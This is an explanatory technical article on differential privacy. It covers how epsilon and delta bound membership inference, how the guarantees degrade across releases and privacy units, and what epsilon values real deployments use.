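# What epsilon and delta in differential privacy mean for membership inference and other concrete leaks

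## What epsilon and delta promise, and why they are hard to read

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that publish something computed from personal data, such as a statistic, a table or a trained machine-learning model. A procedure that meets the condition uses randomness, so its output would look much the same with or without any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006. Its users now include the United States Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

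Older methods removed names and other obvious identifiers, and they failed repeatedly. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and sex together were unique for 87.1% of respondents to the 1990 US census. Other researchers matched supposedly anonymous Netflix viewing histories to public profiles on a film website. Differential privacy avoids this weakness because it assumes nothing about what else an attacker knows. It expresses the strength of protection in two numbers, epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). Both have exact meanings, but a patient cannot tell directly from them whether a published model could reveal their record, and specialists disagree about how to translate them into that risk.

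### One noisy count

The literature calls the randomised procedure a mechanism, and it calls two datasets neighbouring if they differ in the data of one person (or of one other unit that the guarantee protects). A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the mechanism's randomness, while the data stay fixed. D and D′ can swap places, so the limit holds in both directions. If δ is zero, no outcome can be more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on its neighbour. A positive δ allows a probability to exceed that limit by a small amount, at most δ.

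Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a rare disease. The true count is 12, and without one patient, Anna, it would be 11. One person can change a count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity of the query. The Laplace mechanism adds noise to the count, drawn from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. The scale of the noise equals the sensitivity divided by ε (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023, *How to DP-fy ML*). For ε = 1, the scale is 1, and the published count is within 3 of the true count about 95% of the time.

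The figure comes out at 12 or higher with probability 50% if Anna is in the data and 18.4% if she is not. The ratio is 2.72, which is e^1, and no other set of outputs gives a larger ratio, so the mechanism satisfies ε = 1 with δ = 0. Someone who reads "13.2" gains only weak evidence that Anna is in the data, and no later processing of the number can raise the ratio. Halving ε would double the scale of the noise.

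The Gaussian mechanism adds noise from a bell curve rather than a Laplace distribution. The ratio between two bell curves one unit apart keeps growing in the tails, so no finite ε bounds it for every output, and the mechanism needs a δ above zero. Practitioners accept this because Gaussian noise can be smaller than Laplace noise when the output is many numbers, such as a neural network's weights.

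### Privacy units, repeated releases and model training

The privacy unit is whatever one dataset has and its neighbour lacks, such as a person, a single record, a document or a fixed stretch of text. The most common convention defines neighbours by adding or removing one unit. Another convention replaces one unit with a different one, which can change a result twice as much. For example, adding or removing a 1 changes a sum by 1, but swapping a −1 for a +1 changes it by 2. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat a replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong at the same ε.

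Losses add up over releases from the same data. A release with ε = 0.5 and another with ε = 0.7 have a joint ε of at most 1.2, and their deltas add in the same way. This property is called composition, and it is why people call ε a privacy budget. Damien Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* includes Google's pandemic mobility reports, which used ε = 0.44 for each metric. A user could contribute to at most six metrics a day, so the daily total was 2.64. More refined composition rules often give a smaller total ε in exchange for a slightly larger δ.

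DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) applies all this to neural networks. Each step of ordinary training takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which the model's weights should move to reduce the error on that example), and moves the weights along the average gradient. DP-SGD draws the batch at random, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds Gaussian noise before moving the weights. The shortening limits how much any one example can affect a step. A program called a privacy accountant combines the guarantees for all the steps into one. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) discuss a typical case in which 2,000 steps brought an image classifier to 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

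### Guessing who is in the data

Membership inference is the attack closest to the definition of differential privacy. The attacker sees the output and guesses whether a given record was in the dataset. A correct guess is harmful in itself if, say, the dataset covers cancer patients. Researchers usually assume a strong attacker who knows the mechanism and every record except the target's, and so only has to tell two neighbouring datasets apart.

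*On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) measures a membership inference attack by two rates. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members flagged as members. The attacker's advantage is the first rate minus the second. An attacker who flags 60 of 100 members and 10 of 100 non-members has an advantage of 50 percentage points. An attacker who flags every member and half of the non-members has the same advantage, but each flag is much weaker evidence that the record was in the data. Many researchers therefore measure the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

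Other attacks include attribute inference, where the attacker guesses an unknown fact about a person, and reconstruction, where the attacker tries to recover a whole record. Their success has to be compared with a baseline, which is how often the attacker would succeed without seeing the output. If 40% of a town has blood type O, guessing "O" for everyone is right 40% of the time with no leak. An attack that succeeds 45% of the time has an advantage of 5 points, and only those 5 points can be due to the published output. The (ε, δ) condition limits how small the two error rates of membership inference can be at the same time, which also limits these other attacks.

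### Why the numbers resist a practical reading

Epsilon limits a ratio of probabilities, so its practical effect depends on the probability being multiplied. The maximum factor, e^ε, is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. With δ at zero and ε at 8, an output that has one chance in a million without Anna's record may have three chances in a thousand with it, which is still rare. An output that has one chance in ten without her record may become 99.97% likely with it, so the limit has almost no effect in that case. Epsilon values are also hard to compare by eye because the factor grows exponentially. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 8 multiplies the permitted ratio by nearly 1,100.

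Cyffers uses randomised response, an old survey technique, to show how much the setting matters. A person facing a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin and answers truthfully on heads. On tails, they toss again and let the second toss decide the answer. The reported answer is true three times in four, making it three times as likely to be true as false, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If the question instead has 3,790 possible answers, one for each available emoji, the reported emoji is wrong 99.92% of the time at the same ε. For it to be right three times in four, ε must rise to about 9.3. Cyffers concludes that intuitions from small examples make large values of ε look more dangerous than they usually are.

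That holds for an attacker who starts with no idea which emoji is right. An attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two and then sees one of them reported gets odds of more than 11,000 to 1 that it is the right one. The protection therefore depends on the attacker's ignorance, which differential privacy was meant not to rely on.

Delta has a different problem, since the same value can allow either a rare disaster or a harmless tail of unlikely outcomes. Suppose a mechanism publishes each of a hospital's patient records in full with probability δ. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, because Anna's record affects the output only if it is published, which happens with probability δ. With a million patients and δ = 10⁻⁵, each run publishes the full records of about ten people.

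By Kulynych and Honkela's figures, the noisy count from before, now with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, satisfies ε = 4.4 at the same δ of 10⁻⁵. This looks much worse than ε = 0, but the mechanism never prints anyone's record. Its privacy loss, meaning the logarithm of the ratio for the output that actually appears, also rarely exceeds ε by much. The loss is above 4.4 in about five runs in 100,000 and above 5.4 in only about one in two million. Ponomareva and colleagues call the first mechanism's kind of failure "catastrophic" and the Gaussian kind "graceful", and they note that the common mechanisms do not fail catastrophically. A reader who has only the pair (4.4, 10⁻⁵) cannot tell which kind of failure it allows.

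Delta measures only the part of an outcome's probability that exceeds what the factor e^ε allows. *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) uses a common shorthand, describing δ as the probability that the ε guarantee fails. In the Gaussian example, the loss exceeds ε about five times as often as that shorthand implies.

The usual advice is to set δ far below one divided by the number of records, so that even the record-publishing mechanism would expose well under one person on average. Desfontaines, in the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, objects that nobody would use that mechanism in practice, and that δ should depend on the mechanism actually used. It must be vanishingly small if a total failure is possible, but a larger value is defensible for Gaussian noise. This seems right, but it means nobody can judge a δ without knowing the mechanism.

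A mechanism also satisfies many pairs of ε and δ. With the same noise, the Gaussian count satisfies ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, ε = 5.3 at 10⁻⁷ and ε = 5.8 at 10⁻⁸. Kulynych and Honkela's formula also gives ε = 1 at a δ of about 0.13. Together, all the pairs make up the mechanism's privacy profile, but publishers normally report only one. They tend to choose δ based on the size of the dataset, so two reports often use different values. The mechanism with the smaller reported ε can then be the less private one. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

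Finally, ε applies to a particular unit of data, and the unit varies between guarantees. Desfontaines compares a process that guarantees ε = 0.2 for each user's data on each day with one that guarantees ε = 3 for each user's data over a month. The daily guarantee is better for anything a person did on one particular day. Over thirty days, however, the daily values add up to ε = 6, so the monthly guarantee is better for the whole period. Converting a guarantee from small units to large ones can greatly weaken it. Ponomareva and colleagues start from ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for single training examples. If one user may contribute 20 examples, the guarantee for that user becomes ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The problem is worse for text, because the unit is often just the length of passage the model processes at once, which is 128 word fragments in one language model they cite and 626 in another.

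The guarantee also depends on where the noise is added. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) lists this choice and the privacy unit as factors that shape the guarantee, as ε does. In the central model, an organisation collects the raw data and adds noise to what it publishes. In the local model, each device adds noise before sending anything. Google's system for discovering new words typed on its Gboard keyboard has a local ε of 10 and a central ε of 0.32 (at δ = 10⁻¹⁰). The two values differ because they describe what different observers can learn.

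Cyffers accepts that ε is hard to interpret but denies that the definition is at fault. Cyffers argues that privacy risk depends on who receives the information and under what conditions, so any measure that reflects the risk accurately would be hard to interpret too, and that complaints about ε push decision-makers towards methods that hide the problem. The argument is persuasive about context but weaker about δ and the choice of (ε, δ) pair. Those are hard to interpret because a whole privacy profile has been reduced to two numbers, and reporting more of the profile would remove that difficulty.

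### Which values people use

The traditional rule of thumb is that ε should be at most 1. Near, Darais and colleagues cite it in slides for *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, and put "setting and interpreting ε" first in their list of hazards.

Machine learning commonly uses a looser limit of ε ≤ 10. In 2023, Ponomareva and colleagues at Google set out three tiers, calling ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one. Above 10, they consider the guarantee alone insufficient evidence of anonymisation and say developers may need further support, such as trial attacks on the model. The tiers assume that the unit is a user, or that each user contributes at most one example, a condition that is easily omitted when people repeat the number 10. Ponomareva and colleagues describe the limit of 10 as a "currently undocumented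 but still widely used goal". They defend it with existing deployments, published accuracy figures and the results of attacks, and the loss of accuracy under stricter limits is clearly a factor. The best private model they could cite for ImageNet, a large image-recognition test, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8 without extra data, against 76.8% for the same model without privacy. No theorem singles out 10, where the permitted ratio is about 22,000.

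Deployments spread more widely still, as a selection from Desfontaines's list shows.

| Deployment | ε | δ | Privacy unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | 0 | user |
| Wikimedia, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | 10⁻⁵ | user, per day |
| Google, pandemic mobility reports | 2.64 | 0 | user, per day |
| Apple, emoji suggestions (local model) | 4 | 0 | user, per day |
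| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | 0 | one birth |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, trafficking data | 12 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | victim |
| Apple, new words typed (local model) | 16 | 0 | user, per day |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics for marketers | 34.9 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | user, per month and analyst |

The epsilons in the table can't be ranked directly because they cover different amounts of data release. Apple's 16 renews every day, whereas the Israeli figure covers one publication. LinkedIn's 34.9 is the maximum for a single analyst who uses a full monthly quota of queries, each with an epsilon of 0.15.

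Khavkin and Toch surveyed 42 deployments and 81 academic papers and found a median ε of 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profit bodies, and 0.1 for academic research. The gap between research and practice is too large to be explained by how ε is counted. The gap between companies and governments is less informative, because Khavkin and Toch express recurring collection as ε per day where they can, while a government's figure often covers a whole one-off release. They found no reason for the chosen value in 59% of the academic papers and a quarter of the commercial deployments, and several of the rest only pointed to what others had done. Apple defended its values as consistent with those that researchers had proposed, and the Israeli ministry used earlier releases as its benchmark for staying below 10.

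OpenDP, a Harvard-based project that builds open-source privacy tools, observed that neither the 2018 international standard on de-identification nor NIST's draft guidelines explained how to choose reasonable parameters. In 2025 OpenDP and its collaborators launched a public registry of deployments in the hope of "spurring the formation of best practices" (*Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, 2025). The *Deployments Registry* sorts its entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, not by how well the deployments protect people.

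## What the definition implies for an attacker guessing membership

Together, epsilon and delta limit how well anyone can guess whether a particular record was in the data. This limit follows from the definition in a few lines of algebra, and even people who disagree about which measure of leakage to report accept it. It applies even to attackers with unlimited computing power, because the definition covers every set of outputs and therefore every rule for turning an output into a guess.

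### Guessing as a hypothesis test

Suppose a strong attacker knows every record except Anna's and wants to know whether she is among the patients behind the hospital's noisy count. The dataset is either D, which includes Anna, or D′, which does not. Deciding between them is a hypothesis test. The attacker's starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that the dataset was D′, and the attacker rejects it if the output looks too much like it came from D. The probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true is the test's level, which in a membership attack is the false positive rate. The probability of rejecting it when it is false is the test's power, which is the true positive rate.

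Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, imagined two people who each believe that one of them is in the database, and who know both the mechanism and the distribution of the data. When δ is zero, any test of level γ for which of the two is in the database has power at most γe^ε. Hall, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2012), in *Differential Privacy for Functions and Functional Data*, extended the result to positive δ, showing that the power is at most γe^ε + δ for an attacker who knows all the records but one.

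Both papers conclude that such a test is nearly useless because its power barely exceeds its level, so accusing people at random would work almost as well. That conclusion depends on ε being small, and Hall and colleagues assumed throughout that it was below 1. With δ at zero, a test at the conventional 5% level has power of at most 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1. At ε = 3 the formula gives just over 100%, so it places no limit on the test's power.

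The derivation takes one substitution. Any attack, however elaborate, sorts the possible outputs into those that lead to the answer "member" and those that lead to "non-member". Let S be the set that leads to "member", and write TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Then

TPR = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] and FPR = Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The definition of differential privacy holds for every set of outputs, including this one, so

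TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

Call this the direct limit. The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and for the outputs outside S. An output outside S has probability 1 − FPR on D′ and 1 − TPR on D, which gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ,

or, after rearranging,

TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε · (1 − δ − FPR).

This mirror limit matters for attackers who flag many people as members. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who wants to catch 90% of members must also flag at least 73% of non-members. The mirror limit also applies in the case where the direct limit failed. At ε = 3 and a false positive rate of 5%, it caps the true positive rate at 95%, which still allows a very successful attack.

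An attacker may also toss a coin when the output is ambiguous. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows that both limits still apply. The error rates of a randomised rule are an average of the error rates of rules without coins, and an average of pairs that obey both limits obeys them too.

### The region of possible error rates

Kairouz and colleagues state both limits in terms of the two kinds of error. With FNR for the false negative rate, the share of members that the attacker misses, the direct limit becomes

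FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ,

and the mirror limit becomes

FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.

The two inequalities can be plotted in a square with the false positive rate along the bottom and the false negative rate up the side, each from 0 to 1. A perfect attacker would be at the bottom left corner, with no errors. An attacker who ignores the output is somewhere on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the two error rates add up to 1. The inequalities rule out a region around the bottom left corner. The boundary of that region starts on the left edge at a height of 1 − δ and falls with slope −e^ε to a bend where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). It then falls less steeply to the bottom edge, which it reaches at a false positive rate of 1 − δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0, both error rates at the bend are 26.9%.

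The same shape appears upside down on the other side of the diagonal, for attackers who are wrong more often than chance. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) gives all four inequalities and explains the symmetry. Reversing every answer of a bad attack produces a good one, so differential privacy also limits how bad an attack can be. The privacy region is everything between the two boundaries. With δ = 0 it is a rhombus, which shrinks to the diagonal as ε falls to zero and spreads towards the whole square as ε grows.

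Wasserman and Zhou showed that differential privacy limits an attacker's error rates. Kairouz and colleagues proved the converse: if every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets stays inside the region, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private. This holds because each set of outputs defines an attack, so a limit on all attacks is a limit on all sets of outputs, which is what the definition requires. Specifying (ε, δ) is therefore equivalent to specifying the region.

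Authors describe the lower boundary in different ways. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, use the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest possible false negative rate at each false positive rate α:

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε · α, e^−ε · (1 − δ − α)}.

*Continual Learning With Participation Privacy* (2026) uses the power function, which is one minus this curve and gives the highest true positive rate. If a mechanism satisfies several (ε, δ) pairs, an attacker's error rates must lie inside all the corresponding regions. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) works out this case for repeated releases.

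### From error rates to advantage

Many papers reduce the region to one number, the attacker's advantage. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines it through a game. The data owner draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it. A fair coin then decides whether the attacker receives a record from the training set or a fresh record from the population. The attacker sees the record and the model, and guesses which way the coin fell. The advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. Since the record is a member half the time, the probability of a correct guess is (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2, and the advantage equals TPR − FPR, as defined earlier.

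For δ = 0, Yeom and colleagues proved that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1. A quick route to their result is to subtract FPR from both sides of the direct limit, which leaves

TPR − FPR ≤ (e^ε − 1) · FPR,

and then to replace FPR by 1, the largest value it can take. Their own proof is longer, because it swaps one training record for a fresh one and averages over the whole training set, but it also ends by replacing an error rate with 1. That last step is wasteful. An attacker with a false positive rate of 1 accuses everybody and has no advantage at all.

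The bound of e^ε − 1 on the attacker's advantage is informative only when ε is small. Advantage can never exceed 1, and the bound reaches 1 at ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, so above that value it rules nothing out. At ε = 1, for example, the bound is 1.72. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) converts it into a limit on accuracy of e^ε/2, which at ε = 1 would be 136%. Of the eight deployments listed earlier, only Microsoft's broadband release, at ε = 0.2, has an ε small enough for this bound to rule anything out.

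Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, started from the same direct limit but solved it for the false positive rate, which must be at least e^−ε · (TPR − δ). Substituting this into the advantage gives

TPR − FPR ≤ (1 − e^−ε) · TPR + δe^−ε ≤ 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε.

This bound allows for a positive δ and never exceeds 1. It is still loose, because the final step sets the true positive rate to 1. By the mirror limit, an attacker who identifies every member must also flag at least a fraction 1 − δ of the non-members, so their advantage is at most δ.

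Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, removed the slack by using both limits together. Adding the two inequalities for the error rates gives

(1 + e^ε) · (FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ).

The sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the advantage, because FNR = 1 − TPR. Putting that in and dividing by 1 + e^ε yields

advantage ≤ 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

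This completes the proof. Kairouz and colleagues had already given the same limit in an appendix, as a bound on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The total variation distance between the output distributions on D and D′ therefore equals the best attacker's advantage.

Humphries and colleagues first proved the bound for the strong attacker, who in their version has two candidates for the one unknown record. They regard this attacker as unrealistically strong and object that a real data owner trains a model once, on one fixed dataset, whereas in this attacker's game a coin flip decides what goes into the training set. They then showed that the bound also holds in the game that Yeom and colleagues defined. Both limits are linear in the two rates, so they still hold after averaging over records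 that the attacker does not know, provided the records are independent of one another.

The table gives the three bounds on advantage when δ is near zero, and the accuracy that corresponds to the tightest bound when half the candidates are members.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 52.5% |
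| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 62.2% |
| 1 | empty | 0.63 | 0.46 | 73.1% |
| 2 | empty | 0.86 | 0.76 | 88.1% |
| 4 | empty | 0.98 | 0.96 | 98.2% |
| 8 | empty | 0.9997 | 0.999 | 99.97% |
| 10 | empty | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 99.995% |

For ε up to about 1, the tight bound is close to ε/2. The choice between the bounds matters most between ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, where the bound of Erlingsson and colleagues overstates the possible advantage by 0.15 to 0.17. By ε = 4 the two nearly agree, because both allow almost any advantage.

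Humphries and colleagues conclude that values of ε up to 0.1 defeat membership inference completely, values around 1 give intermediate protection, and values of 10 or more give no worst-case guarantee on advantage. Their formula suggests that the guarantee is mostly gone well before 10, since at ε = 4 an attacker could be right 98 times in 100. This bound therefore doesn't support the limit of ε ≤ 10 that is common in machine learning, and defending that limit requires other evidence, such as how real attacks perform. For example, Erlingsson and colleagues ran a simple attack on a classifier with ε = 10, trained on a standard set of shopping records. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack caught 7.8% of members, while the ceiling at that rate is above 99.99%.

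The ε used with the table also has to match the game's definition of neighbouring datasets. The game that Yeom and colleagues defined compares a model trained with Anna's record to one trained with somebody else's in its place, so the relevant ε is the one for replacing a record. If a publisher reports ε = 1 for adding or removing a record, the ε for replacing one may be as high as 2, which would raise the ceiling on advantage from 0.46 to 0.76.

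### Randomised response reaches the ceiling

Nobody can improve on the last formula from the mechanism's ε and δ alone, because randomised response, applied to the single fact of whether Anna is in the data, meets it exactly. It gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = ln 3 the answer is true three times in four, as in the coin-tossing survey.

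The attacker's best plan is to believe the report. The attacker then says "member" 75% of the time if Anna is in the data and 25% of the time if she is not, so the advantage is 0.5. The formula gives the same value, (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

Kairouz and colleagues describe a version of randomised response for positive δ. With probability δ the mechanism reveals the truth unmistakably, and otherwise it behaves as before. An attacker can then reach every point of the privacy region, not only the bend where advantage is greatest. They also proved, using a 1953 theorem, that no other mechanism with the same ε and δ leaks more about the choice between two neighbouring datasets. Anyone who holds the output of this randomised response can randomly process it to produce output with exactly the same distribution as the other mechanism's. Processing cannot add information, so the other mechanism leaks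 at most as much. Kairouz and colleagues could therefore work out the worst case for any number of repeated releases by studying randomised response alone.

Ordinary ways of adding noise can also reach the worst case. Suppose the hospital adds whole-number noise to its count, from a distribution in which each step away from zero is e^ε times less likely than the one before. Kairouz and colleagues show that this mechanism is as revealing as randomised response. At ε = 1, the published count is 12 or higher with probability 73.1% if Anna is in the data and 26.9% if she is not, so the attacker gets the full advantage of 0.46. Laplace noise protects Anna slightly better. The attacker's best rule is then to guess "member" when the published figure exceeds 11.5, which happens 69.7% of the time with her record and 30.3% without it, for an advantage of 0.39.

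Attacks on other releases fall much further short of the bound. For the Gaussian version of the count, with ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula allows an advantage of up to 0.98, but the best possible attack achieves 0.38. Closing that gap requires describing the mechanism with more than one (ε, δ) pair. Thudi and colleagues add that the bound is only as tight as the guarantee itself, which has to hold for all datasets, including ones much more vulnerable than the real one. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes a related point about its table of maximum power, which applies the direct limit at different values of ε. It describes these maxima as the power against a mechanism that uses its whole privacy budget to reveal one person's information. A hospital that publishes a single count comes close to doing that, but a release that spreads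 the same budget over many statistics will often reveal less about any one fact.

### What advantage hides

The attack on randomised response has a false positive rate of 25%, so running it on 10,000 people outside the dataset would wrongly identify about 2,500 of them as members. An attacker who wants to name individuals with confidence needs a far lower rate, and a limit on advantage gives little idea of how well an attack can do at such a rate.

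At a false positive rate of 0.001, with ε = ln 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the direct limit on the true positive rate is 3 × 0.001 + 0.00001, or 0.00301. The attacker catches at most about three members in a thousand while wrongly flagging one non-member in a thousand, for an advantage of about 0.002. An attacker can reach the maximum advantage of 0.5 only by accepting many more false positives. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore bound the advantage at each false positive rate α by 1 − f(α) − α. This expression peaks at the bend in the boundary, where it equals the bound that Humphries and colleagues proved.

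At larger values of ε, similar ceilings on advantage can allow very different attacks. The ceiling is 0.96 at ε = 4 and 0.999 at ε = 8, so the two guarantees look almost equally weak by this measure alone. At a false positive rate of 0.001, however, the highest possible true positive rate is 5.5% for ε = 4 and 99.97% for ε = 8. The limit at this false positive rate grows in proportion to e^ε until ε reaches about 6.9, where it is 99.9%. The choice between 4 and 8 could therefore determine whether an attacker can pick out a few members or almost all of them.

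The low figure for ε = 4 is only partly reassuring. If half the candidates are members, an attack that reaches this ceiling flags 5.5% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so about 98% of the people it flags are members. Thudi and colleagues prefer to bound this percentage, the attack's precision, because they argue that an attacker gains far more from being certain about one person than from being roughly right about everyone. Precision also depends on the proportion of candidates who are members, and therefore on the attacker's prior beliefs.

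Two attacks with the same advantage can also imply very different guarantees. One attack flags 52.5% of members and 47.5% of non-members, and another flags 5.1% of members and 0.1% of non-members. Both have an advantage of 0.05. If δ is zero, the first attack is possible with an ε of about 0.1. The second flags members 51 times as often as non-members, which requires an ε of at least 3.9.

Delta matters most when the false positive rate is zero. The direct limit then reduces to TPR ≤ δ, so δ is the highest probability with which an attacker could identify a member with no risk of a false alarm. The mechanism that publishes whole records with probability δ reaches this limit, yet at δ = 10⁻⁵ an attacker's advantage against it is only 0.00001.

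The loss of information also shows when researchers use these inequalities in reverse, to infer from a successful attack how large ε must be. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues give the formula

ε ≥ max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

In an example from Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, an attacker correctly identifies 65 of 100 members and wrongly flags 25 of 100 non-members, an advantage of 0.40. If those rates are exact and δ is negligible, the bound of Erlingsson and colleagues implies that ε is at least 0.51, and the tight bound on advantage raises this to 0.85. Using both error rates instead of the advantage alone raises it to 0.96. The rates are uncertain because there were only 200 trials, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.52 to 1.27 for the 0.96 estimate.

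## View one: read epsilon as a limit on belief, and keep it small

Error rates describe how an attack performs over many guesses. Someone whose record may be in a dataset worries about how sure one particular reader of the published output will become that the record is there. When δ is zero, the definition of differential privacy sets an exact limit on how much the output can change that reader's belief, and this limit is the best argument for keeping ε at about 1 or below.

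### From prior odds to posterior odds

Suppose that, before the hospital publishes anything, an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Anna is among the patients with the rare disease. Expressed as odds, that is 1 to 99. Bayes' rule gives the odds after publication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Pr[output if Anna is in the data] / Pr[output if she is not].

The last fraction is the ratio that differential privacy limits. With δ at zero it lies between e^−ε and e^ε for every possible output, so no output can multiply or divide the odds by more than e^ε. An attacker who starts with probability p therefore ends with a probability of at most

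e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p).

If the odds start at 1 to 99, they can rise to at most 2.72 to 99 at ε = 1, a probability of 2.7%. At ε = 8 they can reach 2,981 to 99, or 97%. The table gives the highest possible belief for other starting points.

| Belief before | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.027% | 0.074% | 0.54% | 23% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 36% | 97% |
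| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 45% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

Desfontaines, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, gives a similar example in which ε = 7 lets a 10% suspicion rise to more than 99%, and comments, "Not a great privacy guarantee!" The emoji survey that Cyffers uses to defend large values of ε looks safer only because the odds for each emoji start at 1 to 3,789.

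The statistician de Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, advises against justifying a large ε by assuming that attackers start with little suspicion, because what attackers know depends on the context and changes over time. De Fondeville prefers to report the largest factor by which a belief can grow, whatever its starting level. This measure is similar to relative risk in epidemiology, and when δ is zero it is at most e^ε.

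Privacy losses add up across releases, so keeping ε small means keeping the total small. Eight yearly releases at ε = 1 can together raise a 1% suspicion to 97%, just as one release at ε = 8 can.

### Beliefs with and without one person's record

The calculation assumes the attacker's beliefs about the other records do not depend on whether Anna is in the data. If the disease runs in her family, her presence makes her relatives' presence more likely, and the count can reveal more about her than the formula's limit.

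A study can also change beliefs about people who took no part in it. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, describe an insurer that learns from a clinical study how smoking affects the lungs and raises premiums for all smokers. Alice, a smoker, pays more whether or not the study used her data. No informative study can rule this out, so a promise that beliefs will barely change cannot hold for every attacker.

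Kasiviswanathan and Smith therefore compare what an attacker would conclude from an output by assuming it came from the real data with what the attacker would conclude by assuming a default value had replaced Alice's record. With δ at zero, the probability that the attacker assigns to any statement differs between the two cases by at most e^ε − 1, whatever the attacker already believes, including about families and other linked records. At ε = 0.1 the difference is at most 10.5 percentage points. The formula is the same as the loosest bound on advantage, and it likewise sets no meaningful limit above about ε = 0.69, where it exceeds 100 percentage points.

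Kasiviswanathan and Smith also explain why the definition has to limit a ratio. Suppose it limited only the difference between two probabilities, as a limit on advantage does, and the maximum difference were one divided by the number of records. A mechanism that published one randomly chosen patient's whole record would then pass, although every run would expose somebody completely. A limit on the odds excludes this mechanism, which is a good reason to prefer that limit.

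### What delta does to the limit

When δ is positive, there may be no limit on how much a result can raise the odds. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, a published count of y multiplies the odds that Anna is in the data by e^(y − 11.5). A count of 12 multiplies them by 1.6, and a count of 16 by 90, which turns a 1% suspicion into 48%. Larger counts would raise the odds further. But even with Anna in the data, the count reaches 16 in only about three runs in 100,000.

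Attackers with badly mistaken beliefs complicate this further. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe a counterexample by Dwork and McSherry that also applies to the hospital. Suppose the attacker is certain that the true count is 11 or 12, when it is really 40. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the noisy count still multiplies the attacker's odds that Anna is a patient by at most 2.72. With Gaussian noise, a noisy count near 40 multiplies those odds by about e^28.5, which convinces the attacker that Anna is a patient whether or not she is.

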